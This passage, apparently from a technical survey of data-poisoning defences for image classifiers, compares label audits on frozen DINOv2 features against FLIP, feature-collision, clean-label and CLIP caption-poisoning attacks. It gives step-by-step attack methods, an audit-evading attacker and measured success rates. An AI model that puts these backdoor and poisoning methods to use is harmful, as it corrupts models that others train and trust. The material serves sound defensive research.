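For example, an image of a truck might be labelled "deer". If 15 of its 20 nearest neighbours are labelled "truck", two "automobile" and three "deer" (these three are also mislabelled trucks), its neighbour disagreement is 17/20 = 0.85. If its similarity is 0.70 to the truck prototype, 0.55 to the automobile prototype and 0.30 to the deer prototype, its prototype margin is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. With the correct label, the same image would have a disagreement of 5/20 = 0.25 and a margin of zero.

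False labels also distort the prototypes, because the defender computes them from the suspect labels. Suppose the average truck and the average deer have a similarity of 0.20, and an attacker relabels 1,200 average trucks as deer, in a class with 5,000 real deer. The deer prototype's similarity to a truck rises from 0.20 to 0.41, and a mislabelled truck's margin falls from 0.80 to 0.59. Dey and Islam therefore test a trimmed version too, which drops the 20% of each class farthest from its prototype and recomputes the prototype. In this example, that removes 1,240 images from the deer class, enough to include every mislabelled truck.

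### An attack that changes only labels

Dey and Islam tested their audits on FLIP, the label-only attack that Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, introduced. To make a model classify triggered trucks as deer, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Train "expert" models on conventional poison, meaning trucks that carry the trigger and the label "deer", and save the weights at intervals.
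2. From a set of saved weights θ, take one training step on a poisoned batch, which gives θ_expert. Take another step from θ on the same batch with the triggers removed and with adjustable labels, which gives θ_labels. Adjust the labels to reduce ‖θ_expert − θ_labels‖² / ‖θ_expert − θ‖².
3. Find the images whose adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class, and give them that class as their label.

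The false labels push the weights in roughly the direction that triggered images would have. With 1,500 labels changed on CIFAR-10, Jha and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 99.8% when FLIP selected the images and 23.0% when the images were chosen at random from the source class. They estimate that an attacker needs just under an hour on one graphics card.

Freezing a pretrained extractor does not stop FLIP. When Jha and colleagues trained only a head on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, changing 1,500 labels still gave an attack success rate of 40.2%. They had designed those labels for a small ResNet, so an attacker who designed them for the transformer might do better.

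The trigger in Dey and Islam's main experiments is a faint wave pattern that changes 951 of an image's 1,024 pixels by at most 6 brightness levels out of 255. The trigger appears only in test images, so the study measures how false labels affect a feature space, not how an extractor responds to a trigger in the suspect images.

### The same audits in four feature spaces

Dey and Islam kept the labels and scores fixed and changed only the features. Two of the feature spaces came from small versions of DINOv2, and two came from ResNet-32 networks trained with the same procedure, one on the poisoned labels and the other on the correct ones.

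The dog-to-cat AUROCs in the first section come from this comparison, which gave 0.546 with the poisoned network, 0.967 with the smaller DINOv2 and 0.995 with correct labels. The next table uses AUPRC, a stricter measure that averages precision (the share of flagged images that are poisoned) over all levels of recall (the share of poisoned images that are flagged). Guessing would give about 0.03, since 3% of the labels are false.

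| Features | Neighbour disagreement, truck to deer | Neighbour disagreement, dog to cat | Trimmed prototype margin, truck to deer | Trimmed prototype margin, dog to cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-32, poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, 22 million parameters | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, 87 million parameters | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

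The control in the last row uses the same architecture and the same 64 features per image, and its audits are nearly perfect. The poisoned network's failure must therefore come from fitting the false labels.

The supervised extractor in the control had already fitted the correct label of every image under audit during training, so disagreeing with its features is nearly the same as disagreeing with those labels. The control therefore does not show how well a supervised extractor would do in practice. It also does not show that DINOv2 works only because it is independent of the labels, since DINOv2 is a much larger model whose features already give 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with nearest neighbours alone.

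Dey and Islam conclude that the outcome depends on the feature space rather than the score, but their figures give less support to the claim about the score. On dog to cat, replacing the poisoned network with the smaller DINOv2 raises the AUPRC of neighbour disagreement from 0.05 to 0.35, and changing the score then raises the AUPRC to 0.73. Changing the score makes almost no difference on the poisoned network's features, so a good score seems to help only once the feature space is sound.

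### Retraining, and the price of SPECTRE

Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), a refinement of the spectral-signature method. The older method looks for poison along the direction in which a class varies most, but clean images may vary more along that direction than the poison does. SPECTRE estimates how the clean images vary, using statistics that a minority of poisoned examples cannot distort much, and rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in all directions, which makes the poison stand out more. The comparison that matters most is between the models retrained after each defence. In a test with 250 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the attack success rate was 88.0% with the older method and 0.1% with SPECTRE.

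SPECTRE uses the features of a model trained on the suspect dataset. Dey and Islam compared it with the trimmed prototype margin on the smaller DINOv2's features and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
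| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

The audit recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false labels, compared with a clean accuracy of 92.57% for a model trained on correct labels. It removed the truck-to-deer backdoor completely, but the dog-to-cat backdoor still worked on about a quarter of triggered images, compared with 6.1% for a clean model.

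Dey and Islam also counted how many correctly labelled images each method would delete to catch 90% of the false labels. They included a filter that deletes the images with the highest loss under the poisoned model.

| Method | Correct labels lost, truck to deer | Correct labels lost, dog to cat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype audit on DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | 90% not reached |
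| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | 90% not reached |
| Loss of the poisoned model | 14,382 | 29,393 |

These totals probably overstate how many images SPECTRE needs to delete. Dey and Islam deleted the same share of every class because, they reasoned, no defender knows the target class. But SPECTRE includes a procedure for identifying that class, and Hayase and colleagues report that it chose correctly for every attack they tested with a success rate above 33%. None of those attacks changed only labels, as FLIP does, so the procedure might fail on FLIP. If it worked, SPECTRE would delete images from only one class. It usually deletes one and a half times the number of poisoned examples, which here would be 2,250 images, fewer than the audit deleted.

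With the target class known, SPECTRE flagged 82.8% of the false dog-to-cat labels but also flagged 1,739 correct ones. Dey and Islam consider this roughly competitive with their own audit, though SPECTRE would still need an estimate of how many labels are false.

The frozen extractor has a clearer advantage in computing time. Extracting DINOv2's features took 278 seconds and training a classifier took 3,372, while scoring all 50,000 labels took less than a tenth of a second. The audit and the final training together took 1.08 times as long as one training run. SPECTRE took twice as long as one run, because the defender has to train a poisoned model before the search can start.

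### When a better detection score leaves a worse model

Dey and Islam also deleted the same number of images with each score and retrained. For dog to cat, where each score removed 2,728 images from the dataset, the results were:

| Score on DINOv2 features | AUROC | AUPRC | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.51% | 53.6% |
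| Neighbour similarity margin | 0.971 | 0.424 | 90.72% | 56.9% |
| Prototype margin | 0.951 | 0.673 | 91.74% | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototype margin | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.04% | 25.7% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.57% | 67.3% |

The neighbour similarity margin is like neighbour disagreement but uses similarities instead of a count. It is the image's mean similarity to the neighbours with the best competing label minus its mean similarity to the neighbours with its own label. Confident learning, a standard method for finding labelling errors, compares each label with a classifier's predicted probabilities.

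The neighbour similarity margin has the highest AUROC, but using it would leave more than twice the attack success rate of either prototype score. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, while the attack success rate depends on the top 5% or so, because no defender would delete most of the dataset. On truck to deer, confident learning left an attack success rate of 51.3%, compared with 0.2% for the trimmed prototype margin.

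AUPRC does better, since it clearly favours the two prototype scores. Dey and Islam point out that it also misorders some pairs, since trimming raises AUPRC from 0.673 to 0.727 but also raises the attack success rate from 23.0% to 25.7%. This reversal is weak evidence because results for the trimmed audit on this attack had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points across three training runs, about as large as the gap. The much larger gap between the prototype scores and confident learning is more convincing.

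### Tests that ignore labels

A frozen extractor helps only if the test uses the labels. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that does not compare labels. The test takes the features of all images in one class from a model trained on the suspect data, reduces them to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. In their experiments, a clean class split into roughly equal halves, while a poisoned class split into a large cluster of genuine images and a small cluster of poisoned ones.

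This test's AUROC on dog to cat fell from 0.903 on the poisoned model's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's. On DINOv2's features, the target class split into clusters of 47.7% and 52.3%, so the cluster sizes showed no sign of poisoning. An AUROC far below 0.5 means the method ranked most mislabelled dogs as less suspicious than real cats, probably because most of the dogs landed in the slightly larger cluster.

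Dey and Islam attribute this failure to DINOv2's lack of a trigger response. That explanation is incomplete, because the training images contain no trigger, so the poisoned model has nothing to respond to either. The figure of 0.903 establishes that the poisoned model's features still separate mislabelled dogs from real cats to some extent. Neighbour disagreement cannot use this separation, because a mislabelled dog among other mislabelled dogs has neighbours with the same false label.

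An attacker can also reduce the separation that such tests need. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks and found that those designed to evade feature-based detection tended to leave little separation between triggered and clean images in the backdoored model. As a trade-off, these attacks were less reliable. Adap-Patch, for example, succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the images poisoned, but only 30.1% of the time with 5% poisoned.

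### False labels that look right

Some dogs look so much like cats that a false label fits their neighbours. Dey and Islam count these images before any attack takes place. For a given pair of classes, they take every image of the source class and calculate what its neighbour disagreement would be if it had the target label:

1 − (share of its 20 neighbours that carry the target label)

The pool of undetectable flips is the number of images for which this value is 0.5 or less. The table compares this number with the prototype audit's results.

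| Attack | Undetectable flips | Attack success without defence | Attack success after audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck to deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The audit removed the backdoor when the pool was empty but left about a quarter of it otherwise. The size of a non-empty pool made no difference, since pools of 72 and 265 led to almost the same attack success rate. Only one of the four attacks had an empty pool, so it could have been easy to defend against for some other reason. A much better test is possible, because 29 of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 have empty pools.

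The neighbour test can miss false labels even when the pool is empty. In the truck-to-deer attack, about 130 of the 1,500 false labels had a disagreement of 0.5 or less. FLIP had also changed the labels of about 200 images that were not trucks, and these may account for some of the misses. The test can also miss a false label when neighbouring images have the same false label. In the dog-to-cat attack, FLIP relabelled 1,416 of the 5,000 dogs. If it had chosen them at random, a mislabelled dog whose 20 neighbours were all dogs would have about six neighbours with false labels. Where false labels cluster more tightly, they can form a majority of the neighbours.

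A defender cannot compute the pool exactly for a suspect dataset, because doing so requires correct labels. Dey and Islam did not test whether suspect labels would give a useful estimate.

### An attacker who knows the audit

Dey and Islam also simulated an attacker who knows the extractor, the score and the threshold. This attacker selects the labels that FLIP ranks highest for changing, but only from images whose score would stay below a chosen limit.

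The prototype margin had protected the model best until then, but it was easier to evade than neighbour disagreement. When the attacker targeted the prototype margin in the dog-to-cat attack, that score detected only 1.4% of the false labels, while neighbour disagreement detected 58.5%. Under the same limit on false alarms, the attacker could place 579 false labels below the prototype threshold but only five below the neighbour threshold. Neighbour disagreement can take only 21 values when k is 20, which leaves the attacker little room for small adjustments.

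In a test where the defender deleted 5% of the dataset, switching to the score that the attacker had not targeted did not clearly help the retrained model.

| Score the attacker evades | Audit with neighbour disagreement | Audit with prototype margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour disagreement | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Prototype margin | 22.2% | 24.2% |

The cells give attack success rates averaged over three runs. Against the attacker who evaded the prototype margin, neighbour disagreement caught 45.0% of the false labels and the prototype margin caught 28.4%, but the difference in attack success rate was too small to distinguish from chance. Dey and Islam conclude that catching and deleting more false labels eventually stops making the model safer.

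The audits lowered the attack success rate by only 4 to 5 percentage points, so even without a defence these attacks would have succeeded on less than a third of triggered images, compared with 94.7% for ordinary FLIP. The attacker had to give up most of the attack's effectiveness to stay hidden, so the audit helps even when it finds few false labels.

This attacker only used FLIP's existing results to choose which images to relabel. A stronger attacker would search for new labels that both install the backdoor and evade the audit, and it might lose less.

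### Choices for a practitioner

The larger DINOv2 model in the comparison raised the AUPRC of the trimmed prototype margin from 0.73 to 0.87 for dog to cat, but only from 0.98 to 0.99 for truck to deer. Feature extraction took 1,190 seconds, about a third as long as a training run. The larger model seems worth using when classes resemble one another, although Dey and Islam did not retrain classifiers after auditing with it.

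The extractor also has to separate the classes in the defender's own domain. *Semiconductor SEM Image Defect Classification Using Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that microscope images with the same type of defect clustered in the features of an unmodified DINOv2. This is encouraging for industrial inspection, but the study did not look for false labels. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method for medical images, which tracks how uncertain a classifier remains about each image during training. It reports strong results on four datasets with ordinary labelling errors, but the method trains on the suspect labels, so it may do worse against an attacker who chose the labels to be easy to learn.

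A defender using CLIP can compare images by their features or by the class probabilities that CLIP computes from text descriptions. *LEMoN* (2024) found that a neighbour test worked better with the features.

The trimmed prototype margin is the better default score. In the tests against ordinary FLIP, it left the least attack success, except on one attack where the untrimmed version did negligibly better. It also doesn't require choosing k. Neighbour disagreement is harder to evade and could serve as a second check, but nobody has tested deleting the images that either score flags.

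There is no agreed rule for choosing k, the number of neighbours. Peri and colleagues recommend one to two times the number of images per class, which would be 5,000 to 10,000 for CIFAR-10. They based this on a small dataset with 50 images per class, where it meant 50 to 100. Dey and Islam obtained the best AUPRC with 200 neighbours on truck to deer and 50 on dog to cat. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) uses 100, because the nearest ten neighbours of a mislabelled deer may all have the same false label while more distant ones are correct.

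Peri and colleagues also found that their test, Deep k-NN, became less reliable when the target class was less than about 70% as large as the others. Copying images from small classes until all classes were the same size solved this. They tested attacks that aim to make a model misclassify one particular test image, and they used extractors trained only on clean data. Deep k-NN therefore began as an audit with a clean extractor, although Dey and Islam group it with the methods that search a poisoned model.

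For neighbour disagreement, a natural rule is to delete an image when more than half its neighbours have a different label. Otsu's method, an alternative that needs no knowledge of the poison, sets the threshold that best separates the scores into two groups.

| Score and rule | Truck to deer: deleted | Truck to deer: poison caught | Dog to cat: deleted | Dog to cat: poison caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
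| Neighbour disagreement, above 0.5 | 2,981 | 91.3% | 2,728 | 67.7% |
| Neighbour disagreement, Otsu | 5,746 | 99.1% | 5,917 | 95.7% |
| Prototype margin, above 0.5 | 61 | 4.1% | 3 | 0.2% |
| Prototype margin, Otsu | 1,405 | 88.3% | 1,630 | 70.8% |

A threshold of 0.5 is useless for the prototype margin, which has a different scale. In the retraining experiments, Dey and Islam counted the images that neighbour disagreement flagged above 0.5 and deleted the same number of images with the highest prototype margins. A defender can use this rule without knowing how many labels are false. When applied to neighbour disagreement, Otsu's method caught more of the poison but deleted about twice as many images, and Dey and Islam did not measure how this affected the retrained model.

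An auditor can also down-weight or relabel suspect examples instead of deleting them. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (2024) uses neighbours in DINOv2's features to estimate how reliable each label is, then gives unreliable labels less weight. Relabelling was decisive in some of the previous section's defences, but those datasets contained triggered images, and the new model learned to ignore the trigger from these images once they were correctly labelled. FLIP leaves no triggered images in the dataset, so relabelling may help less against it.

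Clean accuracy after retraining shows whether the audit deleted too much, but it is weak evidence about the backdoor. Measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which researchers know but a defender usually doesn't. A defender could instead plant a known attack in a copy of the dataset, run the same audit, retrain and test that trigger. FLIP needs little enough compute for this. A low success rate would show that the audit can stop this kind of attack on these classes, though another attack might still get through.

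The defender should also look at a sample of the deleted images. With Otsu's rule, about 94% of the images that the prototype margin flagged in the truck-to-deer attack had false labels. A person who saw hundreds of trucks labelled "deer" would have good reason to suspect the annotator. Dogs labelled "cat" are weaker evidence of an attack, because honest annotators also confuse the two.

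## Attacks that succeed although the extractor is clean

Clean-label poisoning uses correctly labelled samples, so a label audit finds no errors even when it works as intended, and the poison can reach the final classifier despite the clean extractor. Other attacks exploit the head, which the defender has to train on suspect data even when the extractor is frozen.

### Correct labels leave an audit nothing to find

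Suppose the attacker in the running example stamps the white square on 500 photographs of deer, instead of on trucks and ships, and leaves their "deer" labels unchanged. A clean extractor places a stamped photograph among other photographs of deer. If 18 of its 20 nearest neighbours have the label "deer", its neighbour disagreement is 0.10, and its prototype margin is probably zero. The defence fails at the scoring step because both scores measure whether a label is wrong, and the attacker changed only pixels.

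GSSD and VIBE use outlier tests to find clean-label poison whose features lie far from those of ordinary images. The features of a deer image with a small white square added probably don't lie that far away.

Clean-label attacks are often weak when the attacker poisons only a small share of the target class. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can do much better with the same kind of public extractor that defenders use. The attacker supplies the images of one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the defender's network. They use the extractor to find the images that least resemble the rest of their class, and put the trigger on those. A network has trouble recognising an odd-looking deer as a deer, so it relies more on the trigger.

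The table gives attack success rates against a ResNet-18 with 10% of the target class poisoned. SIG is a faint wave pattern across the whole image.

| Dataset | Trigger | Random images | Chosen with a self-supervised extractor | Chosen with a supervised extractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 45.0% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 37.6% | 52.9% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SIG | 60.5% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
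| GTSRB | BadNets | 5.8% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| GTSRB | Blended | 41.5% | 48.0% | 47.9% |
| GTSRB | SIG | 48.1% | 57.1% | 56.1% |

On CIFAR-10, 250 BadNets images chosen with the self-supervised extractor were more effective than 1,000 random ones (86.2% compared with 78.3%). The gain was smaller on traffic signs, which look little like the extractors' training photographs. The choice of images also matters for Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger. With 25 poisoned images, its success rate was 13.1% on the most typical images, 56.2% on random ones and 89.7% on the most unusual ones.

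A label audit is most likely to delete unusual images, since more of their neighbours come from other classes. It may therefore remove some of this poison, but it would also delete genuine images of unusual-looking deer.

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports that choosing which texts to poison also strengthens clean-label attacks on text classifiers. *CBV* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on vision-language models, which process images and text together. The attacker publishes a poisoned dataset without knowing which model someone will train on it.

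### Feature collision

An attacker who knows the extractor's weights can make an image of one class resemble an image of another in feature space, without needing to know the training data or control the labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced this technique as feature collision in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker wants the classifier to mislabel one particular test image, for example to label a photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker does not alter that photograph, so this is a triggerless attack rather than a backdoor attack.

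The poison is a photograph that a person sees as a dog and correctly labels "dog", but whose feature vector z_p nearly coincides with the fish's vector z_t. The head's preference for "dog" over "fish" differs between the two images by

(w_dog − w_fish) · (z_t − z_p)

which is close to zero when the vectors nearly coincide. Training makes the head call the poison a dog, and the fish then gets the same label. The extractor is clean and the label is correct, so what breaks is the training of the head.

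Shafahi and colleagues froze an InceptionV3, a CNN pretrained on ImageNet, and trained a head on it to tell dogs from fish, with one poisoned image in the training set. They repeated the attack for 1,099 target test images, and the classifier mislabelled every target, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

Freezing the extractor prevents it from learning from the poison, but makes this attack easier because the attacker can calculate in advance what features it will produce for any image. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a smaller network on CIFAR-10, the early layers changed so that the poison's features returned to those of its own class. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

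The success rate was also perfect partly because the task was easy. The head had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image. When Han and colleagues tested feature collision on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, it succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials, even with 500 poisoned images and no defence. Bullseye polytope, a later attack that surrounds the chosen image with poison in feature space, succeeded in 95% to 100%.

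Success also depends on which image the attacker wants misclassified. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran both attacks on a head above a frozen CIFAR-100 extractor. The attacks succeeded much less often on images that clean models classified reliably throughout training. For a different attack on networks trained from scratch, the success rate was 47% on the most reliably classified airplane images and 94% on the least reliably classified. The average success rate over random images is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to any one image.

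Collisions can also install a true backdoor. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack in which the poisoned images look like the target class and are correctly labelled, but their features resemble those of triggered images from another class. The trigger never appears in the training data, so searching for it there would find nothing.

"Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks" reports an attack on AlexNet, an early CNN, with all but the last layer frozen and 100 poisoned images added to 800 genuine ones of the target class. Across ten pairs of ImageNet classes, accuracy on triggered images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images was still 98.2%. An ordinary BadNets attack, with wrong labels and a visible trigger, did about as well, reducing accuracy on triggered images to 42.4%. With 20 classes instead of two, the hidden trigger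 succeeded on 69.3% of images from one chosen class, but on only 30.7% when the attacker tried to redirect images from every class.

The spectral-signature method, which needs an amplified trigger, failed here even when given the target class. In eight of the ten pairs, it deleted 135 genuine images and none of the 100 poisoned ones.

### When a neighbour test catches a collision

A collided image looks correctly labelled to a person, but its features place it among images of another class, as with the poisoned dog among fish. A label audit can therefore find it if the audit uses the extractor that the attacker targeted. Peri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 sets of 50 poisoned images. Their Deep k-NN test, with 5,000 neighbours, found 799 of the 800 poisoned images and deleted only 0.6% of the clean ones, and none of the attacks worked afterwards.

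Han and colleagues used the same number of neighbours as Peri and colleagues but detected far fewer poisoned images. Out of 500, Deep k-NN detected between 34 and 115 for feature collision and between 65 and 219 for bullseye polytope, depending on how strongly the attacker altered the images. Peri and colleagues had counted only poison sets that succeeded when no defence was used, whereas most of the feature collision attacks in Han and colleagues' tests failed. A poisoned dog image that never gets close to the target fish in feature space probably still has other dogs as neighbours, so Deep k-NN would not flag it.

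That cannot explain the low detection rate of bullseye polytope, because this attack almost always worked. Its poisoned images surround the chosen image, so they may not need to lie as close to it. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that Deep k-NN with few neighbours removed less poison from this attack than from an earlier one. The paper also notes that an attacker could plan for such tests, as the audit-aware attacker in the previous section does.

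Images that collide in one feature space may not collide in another. If a defender audits with DINOv2 but trains the head on InceptionV3, the poisoned dog may sit among ordinary dogs in DINOv2's features and still collide with the fish in InceptionV3's. It would be sensible to run the neighbour test on the features the head will use, as well as on those of a separate extractor.

### Lower accuracy behind a trustworthy extractor

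Some attackers want to reduce the classifier's overall accuracy. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* whether attackers can do this when the extractor is fixed and trustworthy. Their attacker knows the training data, the extractor's weights and the training procedure, and can add training images but not change existing ones.

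In the experiments, 1,500 poisoned images were added to CIFAR-10, equal to 3% of the dataset, and only a head was trained. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. In the "realistic" column, the attacker tries to keep each poisoned image close to an original photograph. For the last three extractors, the losses in that column were measured after the defender deleted images with abnormal pixel values.

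| Frozen extractor | Accuracy without poison | Loss, unrestricted images | Loss, realistic images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, self-supervised on CIFAR-10 | 89.71% | 29.54 | 6.30 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised on ImageNet | 93.03% | 39.35 | 7.21 |
| Vision transformer, self-supervised on ImageNet | 98.90% | 40.12 | 6.33 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | 92.30% | 41.20 | 7.05 |

The images in the unrestricted attack were meaningless noise. For the two ResNets trained without text, their values were at least 100 times as large as normal, so a simple range check would remove them. The realistic attack is the more serious threat, because a defender who does not know what accuracy to expect could overlook a loss of six or seven points. The loss was larger, at 15.33 points, on scans of lymph-node tissue, which differ greatly from the ImageNet photographs the extractor was trained on.

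As with feature collision, the attack exploits the training of the head. Freezing the extractor does protect against a different attack, which slightly alters every training image so that a network learns little of use from them. On CIFAR-10, that attack reduced accuracy by 74.84 points for a network trained from scratch, 26.43 points for a pretrained network with all layers trainable, and 7.55 points for one with the extractor frozen. Lu and colleagues suggest that adding a fixed extractor could become a defence against such attacks.

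### SAGE: a vote among verified images

If all the labels are correct, a defender needs other evidence of poisoning. SAGE, a defence by Han and colleagues, ignores the class labels and compares the training images with a few that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned.

The comparison uses the ResNet-18 that they trained on CIFAR-100. Its 512 pooled features pass through two more layers, which reduce them to 256 numbers. During training, the network had to predict each image's class from a vote among other images, in which more similar images had more weight. To clean a dataset, SAGE freezes the network and holds the same kind of vote among the verified images:

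g(x) = Σ_j exp(τ · cos(x, j)) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ · cos(x, j))

Here cos(x, j) is the cosine similarity between the features of suspect image x and verified image j. The value g_j is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The scale τ, which the network learns during training, sets how much weight the most similar images get. SAGE deletes x if g(x) is at least 0.5.

For CIFAR-10, the verified set normally has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images from the target class. Suppose that class is frog, τ is 13, and a suspect frog has the following similarities to the verified images:

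| Verified images | Similarity | Weight of each | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 poisoned frogs | 0.90 | 120,572 | 241,143 |
| 2 clean frogs | 0.70 | 8,955 | 17,911 |
| 18 clean images of other classes | 0.20 | 13.5 | 242 |

The vote is 241,143 / 259,296 = 0.93, so SAGE deletes the image. A frog with a similarity of 0.75 to the poisoned frogs and 0.80 to the clean ones would get a vote of 0.34 and stay.

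The result depends heavily on the learned scale, which the paper's appendix reports as about 13 in one experiment and 3.5 in another. With a scale of 3.5, the 18 unrelated images would have much more influence, the first frog's vote would be only 0.44, and SAGE would keep that frog.

### How well SAGE works

Han and colleagues tested three triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10, each at three strengths and with 500 poisoned images. The third attack, gradient matching, works against networks trained from scratch. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average in all nine settings. It deleted 1.5% to 2.0% of the dataset, and between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean. These are the results at the middle strength, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels:

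| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Poison found, SAGE | Attack success, SAGE | Poison found, Deep k-NN | Attack success, Deep k-NN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 25% | 497 | 0% | 85 | 10% |
| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 496 | 0% | 176 | 0% |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 480 | 5% | 39 | 10% |

The detection counts are stronger evidence for SAGE than the success rates, each of which comes from only 20 trials. Against gradient matching, Deep k-NN reduced the success rate from 95% to 10% although it found only 39 of the 500 poisoned images. All the defended models in that test had a clean accuracy of 88% to 91%, compared with 94.86% without a defence. Deleting a few hundred images should not lower accuracy that much, so the defended and undefended models may have differed in some other way that also weakened the attack.

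SAGE found a smaller share of the poisoned images on Tiny ImageNet, 126 of 250. Bullseye polytope's success rate fell from 30% (six successes) to 10% (two successes).

Han and colleagues also tested four clean-label backdoor attacks, with 10% of the target class poisoned. In three of them, the images to poison are chosen by the method from *Wicked Oddities*.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SAGE | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, SAGE |
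| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| BadNets, chosen images | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Blended, chosen images | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| SIG, chosen images | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

These models are still unsafe, since three of the triggers work on more than a quarter of images, but the alternatives did worse. SPECTRE left success rates between 56% and 90% on the three attacks with chosen images. FLARE reduced those rates to about 10% or less, but clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

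### What SAGE needs

The hardest requirement is finding the two poisoned images. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, an expert who inspects images at random has to check about 200 to find two. Recognising them takes more than a quick look, because even professional annotators usually miss such poison. A forensic investigation after an incident might supply the examples, but a defender with no sign of an attack would have little to start from.

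SAGE's results also depend on how the clean examples are chosen. When the experts' clean images covered all classes evenly, two poisoned examples were enough to find most of the poison, and SAGE wrongly deleted about 200 images. With clean images drawn at random, it needed about five poisoned examples and wrongly deleted 1,500 to 2,200 images. SAGE assumes that the experts make no mistakes. A poisoned image among the supposedly clean ones would lead to wrong votes, and Han and colleagues did not test how much harm this does.

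The SAGE paper predicts that the CIFAR-100 extractor will do worse on images unlike ordinary photographs, such as medical scans. It does not test an attacker who tries to evade SAGE. Such an attacker would struggle to target the verified images, because the defender usually selects them after the poisoning, and the attacker may not have access to the extractor's weights. A more promising approach is to make the poisoned images less alike, so that two verified examples reveal little about the others. This would probably make each poisoned image less effective, but by how much is unknown.

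## How a downloaded extractor can be poisoned

The attacks in the previous section succeed even if the extractor is clean. But the maker of a downloaded extractor, anyone who hosts or republishes the file, and the people whose web pages supplied its training images can also plant a backdoor in it. Some backdoors become active only after the user fine-tunes the extractor.

### Poisoned image-text pairs

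An outsider has the least access, because they can only put material on the web and wait for someone to collect it. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested what such an attacker could do to a model like CLIP. They added a patch covering less than 1% of the picture to some images in Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a dataset of 3 million captioned web images. They then gave those images captions that mention the target class and trained models on the altered dataset.

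With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the trigger worked about half the time when the model classified images by comparing them with text descriptions. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall measurably. Attacks that aimed to make the model misclassify one particular photograph, without a trigger, succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned pairs out of 3 million.

The captions planted the backdoor, as false labels do in supervised training. The backdoor shows up clearly in feature space, where two random images normally had a similarity of about 0.1 but reached 0.78 when both carried the patch.

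A head trained on such features does not always inherit the backdoor. Carlini and Terzis found cases where the trigger worked in text-based classification but not with a linear head, and did not explain why. One possible reason is that training also moves the text vectors towards the triggered images, whereas a head learns only from ordinary photographs.

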